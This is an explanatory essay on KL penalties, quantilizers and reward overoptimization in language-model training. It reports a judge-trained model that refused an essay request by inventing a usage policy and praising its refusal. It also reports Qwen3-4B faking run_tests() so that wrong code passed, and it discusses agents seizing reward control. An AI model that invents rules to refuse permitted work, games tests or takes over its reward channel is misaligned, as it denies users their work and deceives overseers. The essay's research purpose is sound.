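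At 114 nats, the matching quantilizer would have a 1/q of about 3 × 10⁴⁹, so closeness to γ offers no useful protection, and safety depends entirely on the pessimistic reward model. Xu and colleagues prove that if rewards have a fixed range and the network can represent the true reward, best-of-n sampling with such a model does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the comparisons cover. The theorem doesn't apply to the policy at 114 nats, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

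The 2015 proposal would have allowed any learnable cost function and compared the agent's cost with γ's. In Xu and colleagues' method, the reward also has to fit the human comparisons. This requirement keeps the reward model from being pessimistic about everything, but it also preserves mistakes that people make consistently. The people who compared GPT-2's summaries preferred copied sentences, so a pessimistic reward model trained on their choices would also have to score copying highly. A cap on the ratios would at least limit how much more often the trained model copied than γ did.

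## Long outputs, repeated training and the quality of the reference model

A cap on the ratios covers one choice at a time, so an agent that makes thousands of choices can keep to the cap in each and still produce a sequence that γ would almost never produce. Taylor pointed this out in the September 2015 post that contains the cost limit.

### Quantilizing each decision separately

In Taylor's example, an agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. Under γ, both numbers are uniformly random. A 0.125-quantilizer that handles the games separately draws each number from the top eighth, between 0.875 and 1. If it handles them as one decision, it draws from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5.

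Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. This happens one time in 64 under γ. It happens every time under separate quantilization, so the expected harm is 64 times that under γ. Under joint quantilization it happens one time in eight, so the expected harm is 8 times that under γ, which is the maximum for q = 0.125.

Separate quantilization earns more here, averaging 1.875 against 1.667 for choosing the pair as a whole. But to bring its cost factor down to 8, the agent would have to use q = 0.354 in each game, and it would then earn 1.646, slightly less. The gap between the two methods grows with the number of decisions, because the cap for T separate decisions is (1/q)ᵀ. An overall cap of 10 for 100 decisions leaves each decision a cap of about 1.023, so the agent would do little more than imitate γ.

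Separate quantilization keeps the original limit in one case, when the harm of a sequence is the sum of the harms of its parts. Each part's expected harm then rises by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does the total. Taylor warned against relying on this, using the example of an agent that buys or sells one share of Google every minute, where γ chooses between the two at random. A computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. The agent's trades could spell out the code of a hostile AI. No single trade is more than twice as likely as under γ, so the agent would be at most twice as harmful as random trading if harms added up, but the whole sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely as under γ.

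Taylor did not expect an agent that quantilizes each trade separately to do this. The example shows how much harm the additive assumption can leave out. Taylor left open whether a weaker assumption would permit separate quantilization while ruling out the encoded program.

### Costs that depend on the current state

Kosoy's version of quantilization for sequential problems also assumes that costs add up, but over the situations an agent gets into. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action changes the state with known probabilities. Every state carries a hidden penalty of zero or more, and the cost of a history is a weighted average of the penalties along the way, with later states usually counting for less. If the average penalty under γ is at most k, a policy π guarantees

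E_π[r] − k · max ( d_π(s) / d_γ(s) )

where d(s) is the share of time, weighted in the same way, that a policy spends in state s, and the maximum runs over all states. For example, if a delivery robot spends 2% of its time beside a staircase under γ and 10% under the new policy, the ratio for that state is 5, however many separate moves took it there.

Kosoy proved that the policy with the best guarantee can make each choice using only the current state and the time, and that under the standard form of discounting it needs only the state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it generally has to randomize its choices. It also can't just keep γ's best states and drop the others, because an agent may have to pass through poor states to reach good ones.

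Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what the state records. If the state in the trading example is only the current share price, no set of penalties can represent the danger. If the state includes the computer's whole file, a penalty on the finished program is enough, and the cap keeps that program from becoming much more likely. But there are 2^1,000,000 possible files, and the running time of Kosoy's algorithm grows with the number of states.

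*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies agents that see a false reward in a few states. In the simplest case, the agent can stay in any state. It explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are false and high rewards are common enough, it falls short of the maximum reward by at most about 6%. Picking at random among high-scoring policies doesn't give the same protection, because they may all lead to the same false state. The paper's agent for the general case therefore chooses among policies that get their reward from separate sets of states, though the paper calls this design unsuitable for practical use.

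In a small grid world with one false tile, a standard learning agent spent nearly all its time on that tile and averaged a true reward of at most 0.03. The quantilizing agents averaged 0.67 to 0.77 when there were four good tiles, each worth 0.9, but only 0.05 to 0.38 when there was one good tile, since they had few good places to choose from.

### Small changes in many tokens

A language model makes one decision per token, and the divergences at each token add up. A limit on the total therefore covers the whole text, but a small divergence per token can still amount to a large change over a long output.

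Suppose that at many points in a text, γ gives each of two wordings a probability of 50%, and fine-tuning raises one of them to 60%. The divergence at each point is 0.6 · log 1.2 + 0.4 · log 0.8, or 0.020 nats.

| Number of such points | Total KL (nats) | Largest ratio for the whole text | Favoured wording in at least 60% of places, under γ | Same event, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 38% | 63% |
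| 100 | 2.0 | 83 million | 2.8% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 20.1 | 1.5 × 10⁷⁹ | 1 in 7 billion | 51% |

The change at each point is the same in every row, but in the last row an event that γ would almost never produce has become more likely than not. This is a mild form of the trading example. Any harm would lie in the pattern of wordings, and no single word would look suspicious.

Some developers penalise the average divergence per token instead of the total. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a model for catalyst research, divides each output's log ratio by its length. A nat of total divergence then adds a tenth as much penalty in a text of 1,000 tokens as in one of 100, so the penalty is weakest for the longest outputs.

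A change of plan can also add little KL divergence, however long the plan is. If one in 1,000 of γ's outputs adopts a dishonest strategy in its first paragraph and carries it through, a policy that always does so has a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, whether the rest of the text runs to a page or a book. One person replying to the LessWrong question *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* had a similar intuition that the penalty mostly constrains individual sentences and does little to restrain long-term plans. A model could write fluent paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to exploit the reward.

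The post that asked the question suggested that training should limit changes in outcomes rather than in actions. A limit on the divergence of whole texts already does this in a sense, because grouping texts by their consequences can't increase the divergence. But a limit of 7 nats or more allows the model to use the dishonest strategy in every output.

### Moving the reference model

So far γ has stayed fixed, but developers often train a model in several stages and may use the result of each stage as the reference model for the next. Caps on the ratio then multiply. If the first stage makes no output more than 10 times as likely as under γ, and the second makes none more than 10 times as likely as after the first, then no output ends up more than 100 times as likely as under γ. Two rounds with a 0.1-quantilizer and the same ranking give exactly a 0.01-quantilizer.

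KL limits behave worse, because they don't even add. The divergence from γ after two stages is

KL(π₂ ‖ γ) = KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + E_π₂[ log( π₁(x) / γ(x) ) ]

The last term resembles the first stage's divergence, but it averages over the outputs of π₂ instead of π₁. If the second stage concentrates on outputs that the first stage made much more likely, this average can be far larger than the first stage's limit.

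The next table shows the maximum probability, over eight stages, of an event that has a probability of one in a million under γ. Each stage has a KL limit of only 0.1 nats. For comparison, the table also gives the maximum when each stage is a quantilizer with the same divergence, which means 1/q is 1.105.

| Stages completed | Maximum under KL limits | Maximum with quantilizers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.1 in a million |
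| 2 | 8.7% | 1.2 in a million |
| 4 | 44% | 1.5 in a million |
| 6 | 86% | 1.8 in a million |
| 8 | 100% | 2.2 in a million |

The eight limits add up to 0.8 nats, but the final policy is 13.8 nats from γ. A single limit of 0.8 nats with a fixed reference model would have kept the event's probability below 8%.

With a penalty instead of a limit, one round of ideal training multiplies γ by exp(r/β), and a second round with the same reward multiplies it by exp(r/β) again. N rounds at strength β therefore give the same policy as one round at β/N. In the hotel example, four rounds at β = 2 are equivalent to one at β = 0.5, and the probability of flattery rises from 4.7% to 69.5%. Repeatedly resetting the reference model gradually removes the penalty's effect, even though β stays the same.

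Some developers reset the reference model in this way during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports replacing it with the latest policy every 400 steps for one model built on Qwen-32B, with a β of 0.001. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained in a series of runs on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. As training went on, the KL term tended to dominate the objective and the updates shrank, so the team reset the reference model and the optimiser when validation scores fell or stopped improving. The team argued that a fixed reference can penalise "beneficial divergence from the base model". The resets allowed training to continue, and the finished model scored 14.7% higher on mathematics than the model it started from.

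*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) resets the reference model late in training, when the model has to reason almost entirely in a new language. Removing the reset and the KL penalty together lowered performance substantially, but this doesn't show how much the reset contributed.

These projects use the penalty to keep training stable. A recent reference model may be better for that, but it is poorly suited to keeping the model close to a trusted γ. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, makes this distinction. It warns that refreshing the reference "changes what KL means", and advises developers who want to preserve the base model's abilities to keep the reference fixed and either raise β or stop training earlier.

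The argument for moving the reference is better when the developers also collect new feedback. A reward model just trained on comparisons of the current model's outputs is most reliable on those outputs, which is part of what Taylor's theorem requires of γ. But the people comparing outputs may fail to notice some harms, and those can accumulate from one round to the next.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter model over four rounds, collecting new comparisons each time and using a much larger reward model to stand in for human judgement. Starting every round from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust choice. When each round started from the latest model instead, divergence from the original built up. The model did not recover from overoptimization in the early rounds, and its average true score stayed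 at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new weights did better and led to steady improvement, but the runs that had gone most badly wrong still did not recover.

Wolf and colleagues set β to only 0.0001, so the penalty probably did little. The benefit seems to have come from discarding the previous round's model while keeping its data. The best results came from combining a restart with a reward model trained on the comparisons from all rounds. They note that restarting limits each round's model to what one round of training can achieve.

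### A reference model is not a trusted person

Even with a perfectly enforced cap, a quantilizer inherits the flaws of γ. If one in 1,000 of the reference model's answers contains dangerous advice, a 0.01-quantilizer may give such advice in up to 10% of its answers. Taylor assumed a base distribution that the designers trusted on the whole. But a language model fresh from pretraining predicts text by careful people, careless people, fraudsters and novelists, and its developers did not select these writers for trustworthiness.

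Prompting the model to write as a good person helps only partly. As Jermyn noted in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the model might write as someone who only thinks they are good, because that person's text would fit the prompt just as well. Fine-tuning on answers by hired contractors, as for InstructGPT, brings the reference model closer to people the developers have selected, but it is still a model of those people and may predict their behavior incorrectly.

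A commenter in an online discussion of quantilization pointed out a further difficulty. An excellent model of a person would often predict that person's action with near certainty, leaving a quantilizer nothing to select from. A less accurate model would spread its probability over several actions, but the spread would reflect the model's inaccuracy rather than real variety in the person's behaviour, so the quantilizer would be choosing among the model's mistakes.

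### Acts that the trusted person would never take

Cohen and colleagues turned this concern into a theorem about KL limits. It involves three policies: the trusted person's policy, the policy γ trained to imitate that person, and the new policy π. Training the imitator makes KL(person ‖ γ) small, and the penalty makes KL(π ‖ γ) small. Neither limits KL(π ‖ person), which is what matters for safety.

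Suppose the person never presses a certain button, but γ is uncertain about this and presses it 1% of the time. The KL divergence from the person to γ is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so γ imitates the person very well. If a policy π is identical to γ, the divergence from π to γ is zero, but the divergence from π to the person is infinite because π sometimes presses the button and the person never does.

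The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that uses Bayes' rule. It considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages the predictions of the hypotheses that fit the data. For any event that has never happened before and is easy to describe, each hypothesis has a twin that makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts the actions of a policy that seeks reward as effectively as possible. The two agree about everything that has happened so far, so past data cannot favour the original, and the imitator gives the twin less weight only because its program is longer.

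If the twin's program is 100 bits longer, it has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the original's weight. So once the event has occurred, a policy that switches to seeking reward has a divergence from the imitator of at most 100 · log 2, or about 69 nats. This bound holds however long the policy then runs and however safely the person behaved. A reward-seeking policy can have a short description because a short program can search for high reward. Cohen and colleagues worry most about agents capable enough to get the maximum reward by taking control of the reward system from people.

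More training data helps very little because, although the agent must then wait for a more complicated event, new simple events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

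A cap on the ratio gives more protection than a KL limit in this setting. Suppose the imitator makes the switch with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A KL limit of 10 nats allows a policy to make the switch up to 15% of the time, while the matching quantilizer makes it with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻²⁶. But both limits are relative to the imitator's probability, not the person's, so designers who calculated the expected cost from the person's conduct alone would wrongly set it at zero.

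Other measures of distance can do worse than KL. One is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any event. Cohen and colleagues show that under a limit on total variation, only the actions that maximise the proxy reward become more likely. This happens even if γ copies the person perfectly.

### The silent teacher

No real system can carry out the reasoning the theorem describes, so Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem in Mixtral, an open language model. This is the experiment in which a teacher learned to say nothing because empty replies from the student counted as neutral. Mixtral's base version was both γ and the student, and a separate classifier scored the sentiment of the student's replies.

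They first tried an ordinary KL penalty per token and couldn't find a workable strength. Once the teacher found a good enough exploit, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. They therefore built the limit into the network. They trained three teachers with a limit of 20 nats per conversation and four with a limit of 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

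Most of the divergence came at the start of the conversation. The first few empty replies were unlikely under γ, but once the transcript contained several of them, more silence became likely under γ and added almost nothing to the divergence. The policy in the proof has the same pattern, with one large increase in divergence at the switch and little afterwards.

When conversations were longer but the limit on total divergence stayed the same, the divergence per token was lower. Empty replies were still about as frequent at 10 nats, and they were more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

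GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and rated the untuned teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of them, and the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%. It rated the untuned teacher more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher 96% of the time.

The experiment supports most of the argument. Mixtral gave noticeable probability to silence, a simple behaviour that real teachers probably almost never show, and training amplified it. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple. Mixtral also wasn't imitating trusted teachers. Nobody counted silent teachers in the training data, so the claim that real teachers are rarely silent is a plausible guess.

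### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to replace γ with a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps the hypotheses that the data support best and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do. For example, if it keeps two hypotheses, one in which the person always waits and one in which the person waits with probability 0.9 and acts with probability 0.1, the imitator waits with probability 0.9, never acts on its own and asks for help with probability 0.1.

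If the true description of the person is among the leading hypotheses, which is very likely when the set is large enough, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then within the same divergence of the person. The same holds for quantilizers, since a policy that makes no action more than 10 times as likely as the imitator does also makes no action more than 10 times as likely as the person does. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

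Earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda showed that such an imitator asks for help less often as it learns. But like the Bayesian one, it is impossible to compute, and no current language model approximates it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a first step. They hesitate to recommend using such a group where a catastrophe is possible, because it might leave out an important hypothesis.

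On LessWrong, readers of the paper by Cohen and colleagues mostly questioned how useful such an agent would be. One objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't do themselves, which would need a more direct definition of good and bad. Another replied that if designers can extend past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extend past notions of normal behaviour too. The response was that rewards extend further, since a person can confidently reward a cure for malaria without being able to say in advance which steps towards it would count as normal.

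Cohen and colleagues concede much of this, claiming only to offer a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". The objection applies equally to Taylor's quantilizer, which can't use a plan that γ never produces.

Another reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Checking an image at several resolutions helps defend against such examples, so the reader proposed applying the KL penalty at several scales, to a summary of the conversation as well as to its tokens. A teacher who says nothing for a whole lesson might look far stranger in a summary than in any one line. The reader added that someone would need to test whether γ gives such summaries a low probability.

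## What the penalty does in training practice

The lack of a guarantee would matter less if the KL penalty reliably prevented overoptimization in real training. Testing this means measuring true quality throughout a training run, which would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model to judge quality.

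### A gold reward model

The three worked at OpenAI and used the InstructGPT setting. They treated the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

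The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Single questions are erratic (the best of 30,000 answers, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55), but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the curves for the gold score are

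best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score returns to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the multiple is about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

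Larger proxies had a smaller b, so gold scores fell more slowly when models were optimized against them. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised. They add that a very small, well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behaviour while using little KL. The rare-event calculations showed the same weakness.

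### The penalty as early stopping

All of these runs had β set to zero. In a separate experiment, the team varied β, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty made the KL divergence level off instead of growing throughout training. But at any KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. A developer could have reached the same gold score by training without a penalty and stopping early.

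The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, as the mathematics of the KL-penalised optimum suggests. None of that increase appeared in the gold score, so the gap between the two scores widened. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other runs.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that its result on the KL penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and its experiments mostly used PPO's default settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the model from a recent version of itself. This slows the model's divergence from its initial version, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, though the researchers could not explain why.

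Early stopping is still useful, and a penalty can provide it without the gold score, which developers don't have in practice, though they do have to choose β well. The experiment also measured average quality according to one reward model, so it provides little evidence about rare disasters or about faults that the gold model shares with the proxy.

The paper cites Taylor's workshop paper among proposals for reducing overoptimization but does not compare the penalty with quantilization. Cohen and colleagues made that comparison two years later.

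### Later tests with a stand-in for true reward

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score with a different family of models, using a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion.

Results for the penalty are more mixed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. A penalty with a weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but lowered performance significantly. This is consistent with the penalty acting like early stopping, since a run that stops before its performance peaks never declines. The researchers also combined several reward models conservatively, so that an output scored well only if more than one model gave it a high score. This alone only reduced overoptimization, but adding a penalty with a weight of just 0.01 prevented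 it with no notable loss of performance. A weak penalty may therefore help when added to a better reward, even if it does little alone.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold-reward design with newer models. A 120-billion-parameter language model supplied the gold scores, and a 14-billion-parameter judge trained on those scores supplied the reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every weight. They noted that this agreed with Gao and colleagues' results and left the penalty out of their main experiments.

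Those main experiments also show that a gold score can be far from true quality. With a judge that reasons before scoring, the trained model reached very high gold scores by refusing requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them, and then praising its own refusal. Asked for a 350-word essay on the habits of successful people, it replied that the platform's policy prohibited writing text, and the gold judge accepted this. A gold-reward experiment can detect only errors that lower the gold score.

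*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits the size of a change in the policy but not its direction. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes an alternative that tries to influence the direction. It penalises the steepness of the reward as the model's parameters vary, because its theory links flatter regions with more accurate rewards. In its experiments this worked better than a KL penalty, both with human preferences and with mathematics problems. It also found that resetting the reference model led training to flatter regions where the reward was more accurate. Resets can help with the errors of a learned reward, but they weaken the tie to a trusted γ and so can remove protection against costs that no reward measures.

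### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

From 2025, many developers trained models to reason at length about problems with answers that a program can check. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. It uses this rule instead of a learned reward model because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking. This removes one reason for the KL penalty, which is to limit such hacking. *DAPO* also drops the penalty itself, on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary.

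Other developers dropped the penalty for performance reasons. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that the penalty wasn't essential for large-scale training and could limit growth in response length. The Skywork-OR1 team found that it pulled the model back towards the reference model until the divergence was almost zero, and scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo also left it out. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and still reported substantial gains.

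The trend continued with models that use tools over many steps. Lambert reports in his lecture for the RLHF Book that the developers of GLM-5 dropped the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Lambert also worked on TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer's command line. A small penalty there made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero.

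Some of the strongest evidence for keeping a penalty comes from models that handle images.

- *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without it, and that a β of just 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.
- *APO* (2025) found that a model without the penalty learned faster at first but later got worse at reasoning, which the paper attributes to forgetting. The model with the penalty kept improving and did better on general tests throughout.
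- *SpatialThinker* (2025) compared no penalty, a KL penalty and a chi-squared penalty, giving both penalties a coefficient of 0.01. The KL version did best overall. The chi-squared version did worse than both others on several tasks, despite its better theoretical limit on hidden cost.

Differences in the starting model may explain part of the disagreement. *Scaling Up RL* observes that arguments for removing the penalty often concern base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. A model that already writes good reasoning has more that is worth preserving. Almost all the arguments on both sides concern stability, speed and retained skill, and none depends on the reference model being safe.

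Reinforcement learning may also keep a model fairly close to its starting point without a penalty. Lambert's lecture shows a run with β at zero in which the divergence rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed. It also cites a study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that a model trained on its own outputs tends to reach solutions closer to the original than one trained on fixed examples, and so forgets less. Their measure of forgetting depends on the KL divergence with the original model as the first argument, which rises only slightly when a model learns behaviour that the original almost never showed. If training raises the probability of an event from one in a million to 20%, this divergence can be only 0.22 nats. Retaining old skills is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't acquired a dangerous new habit.

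### Staying close to the sampling model

According to Lambert's lecture, regularisation returned in 2026 for a different purpose. In large training systems, one copy of the model writes replies and another learns from them. The two copies often run on different software, so their probabilities differ slightly. The copy that writes replies may also be several updates behind, particularly in asynchronous training, where learning continues while long tasks are still running. *GLM-5* (2026) describes this kind of training for agents.

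The learning copy must correct for the difference by weighting each token by the ratio of the probabilities the two copies assign to it. If the copies drift apart, some of these weights become extreme and can destabilise training. The drift gets worse as tasks get longer. In TMax, training was stable on tasks where the model took fewer than five turns and became less stable when it took more than ten.

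PPO's usual remedy is to stop rewarding changes once a token's ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. A newer method, DPPO, ignores tokens for which the two copies' distributions differ too much. The version in Lambert's lecture groups all tokens except the chosen one together, so it measures the difference between the probabilities the two copies give the chosen token.

| Token | Probability when sampled | Probability in the learning copy | Ratio | Difference |
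|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| Common | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The rule based on ratios acts on the rare token and ignores the common one, while a rule based on differences does the reverse. Using differences is sensible for stability, because the ratios of rare tokens are noisy and the common token has moved much more of the distribution. It would be the wrong choice for limiting hidden cost, since Taylor's theorem depends on the largest ratio. GLM's IcePop method and a similar one from Kimi also discard the learning signal from tokens on which the copies disagree too much.

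These limits also differ from a KL penalty in a more basic way, because the sampling model is a recent version of the model in training and so changes during training. If each update could make a token 1.2 times as likely, twenty updates could make it 38 times as likely, even though the sampling model and the model in training stay close at every step.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses an objective of this type, which it names after Kimi. In round t, training minimises the average over the current policy's replies of

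( (1/η) · log( π(y | x) / πₜ(y | x) ) − r(x, y) + bₜ(x) )²

Here πₜ is the policy at the start of the round, η sets the step size, and bₜ is a baseline such as the average reward. The expression is zero when π equals πₜ times exp(η · (r − bₜ)). With a suitable baseline, each round therefore gives the optimal policy under a KL penalty around πₜ, with β = 1/η. Repeating the rounds with the same reward has the same effect as resetting the reference model every round.

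### Checkers with loopholes

Automatic checkers are usually harder to exploit than learned reward models, but they also make mistakes. The KL-penalised optimum preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers. If 2% of the answers that a checker accepts for some question are wrong under γ, then 2% of the accepted answers are also wrong at the optimum, whatever β is. Training to this optimum would make accepted wrong answers more common, but only by the same factor as accepted right ones.

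*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested whether ordinary training without a penalty behaves like this. A tiny network answered 64 multiplication questions, and the checker accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted ones. When each question had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut the share to 2.5%. When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16% but varied widely between runs. At three times the learning rate, it rose by about 60 percentage points.

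Because the questions share the network's parameters, a wrong answer becomes more likely on all of them when it is accepted on one, and less likely when it is rejected. An exploit that works on every question is therefore the most likely to spread. The network is far too small for these percentages to carry over to real language models, but the mechanism doesn't depend on its size.

The December 2025 post *Steering RL Training* set up a realistic exploit of this kind. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, was given programming problems and told that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its solutions. The model could define that function itself, replacing the real tests with ones that always pass. Before training, it tried this in 0.09% of answers. It learned the exploit after about 80 to 100 updates of ordinary training, and by the end it gave incorrect solutions with fake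 tests 79% of the time.

### The Persona Hierarchy experiment

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues used the same model and loophole to compare ways of preventing the hack. Passing the real tests and passing the model's own fake tests each earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. Training lasted 200 updates under a prompt that described the model as an expert programmer. The team then tested three runs of each method on 150 new problems, under that prompt and three others, one of which told the model not to hack. An answer counted as a hack if it faked the tests and its solution was wrong.

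The paper tests an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. Its own method also penalises divergence from the initial model, with the same weight, but measures it on replies written without a system prompt. This is meant to preserve the model's default character while leaving it free to change under the training prompt.

| Method | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, average of four prompts | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, average of four prompts |
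|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 39.5% | 0% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 44.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty without system prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated hacking but also most of the benefit of training. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 4.5 without a penalty. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the exact difference is uncertain. The reported comparison includes only one strength of the ordinary penalty, and a weaker one might have preserved more of the gain.

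The penalty probably didn't outweigh the reward for hacking. Always producing an output that has a probability of 0.09% under γ gives a KL divergence of log(1/0.0009), or about 7 nats. At a weight of 0.05, the penalty is 0.35, while the reward is 3 on a problem the model can't otherwise solve. This comparison is rough because the training algorithm, GRPO, rescales rewards within each group of answers. But GRPO also usually averages the penalty over the tokens of a reply, which would make it even smaller. More likely, the penalty slowed learning so much that training didn't find the exploit within 200 updates. This would be a form of early stopping, and longer training might still have led to hacking.

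Zhao and colleagues suggest something similar for their own method, which they think makes training less likely to sample and reinforce the exploit. The method worked across a wide range of weights. Even at a weight of 0.01, hacking stayed at or below 0.7% under the four prompts, although it reached 7.6% under a prompt that explained the loophole and encouraged its use. Larger weights mainly lowered accuracy.

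*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a comparable result with a penalty on the prompt alone. A language model also assigns probabilities to the words of its prompt. The penalty keeps these close to the reference model's but does not apply to the model's replies. Across three tasks, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training, and accuracy was as good or better.

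Both methods use KL divergence from a fixed reference model, but neither resembles a quantilizer. Taylor's cap applies to the outputs the agent actually produces. One of these methods penalizes divergence on the prompt, which doesn't limit the replies. The other penalizes divergence on replies without a system prompt, which doesn't directly limit replies with one. The success of both methods suggests that preventing a hack may depend more on how the model interprets its task than on how far its outputs are from γ.

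Using a detector to identify hacks during training can work better than either kind of closeness. In *Steering RL Training*, penalizing answers that a perfect detector flagged held hacking near zero, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. A detector based on the model's internal activations also held hacking at zero, though it was only about 80% accurate during training. The KL penalty's main advantage against unforeseen exploits is still that it doesn't need examples or a description of the hack, as such detectors do.

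### What developers disclose

In 2022, OpenAI described using the penalty for InstructGPT, and Anthropic described using it for an assistant, with a β of 0.001. Those papers came before training shifted to checked answers and long agent tasks, so they don't show whether either company trains its current models with a KL penalty. More recent accounts come mainly from developers who release their models' weights, such as DeepSeek, which reported its β and how often it reset the reference model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may not make the same choices for their closed models.

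Even when a developer publishes β, readers can infer little about safety from it unless they also know the final divergence for whole outputs, the history of resets and the spread of the log ratios. A developer who uses the penalty only to keep training stable has little reason to measure that spread.
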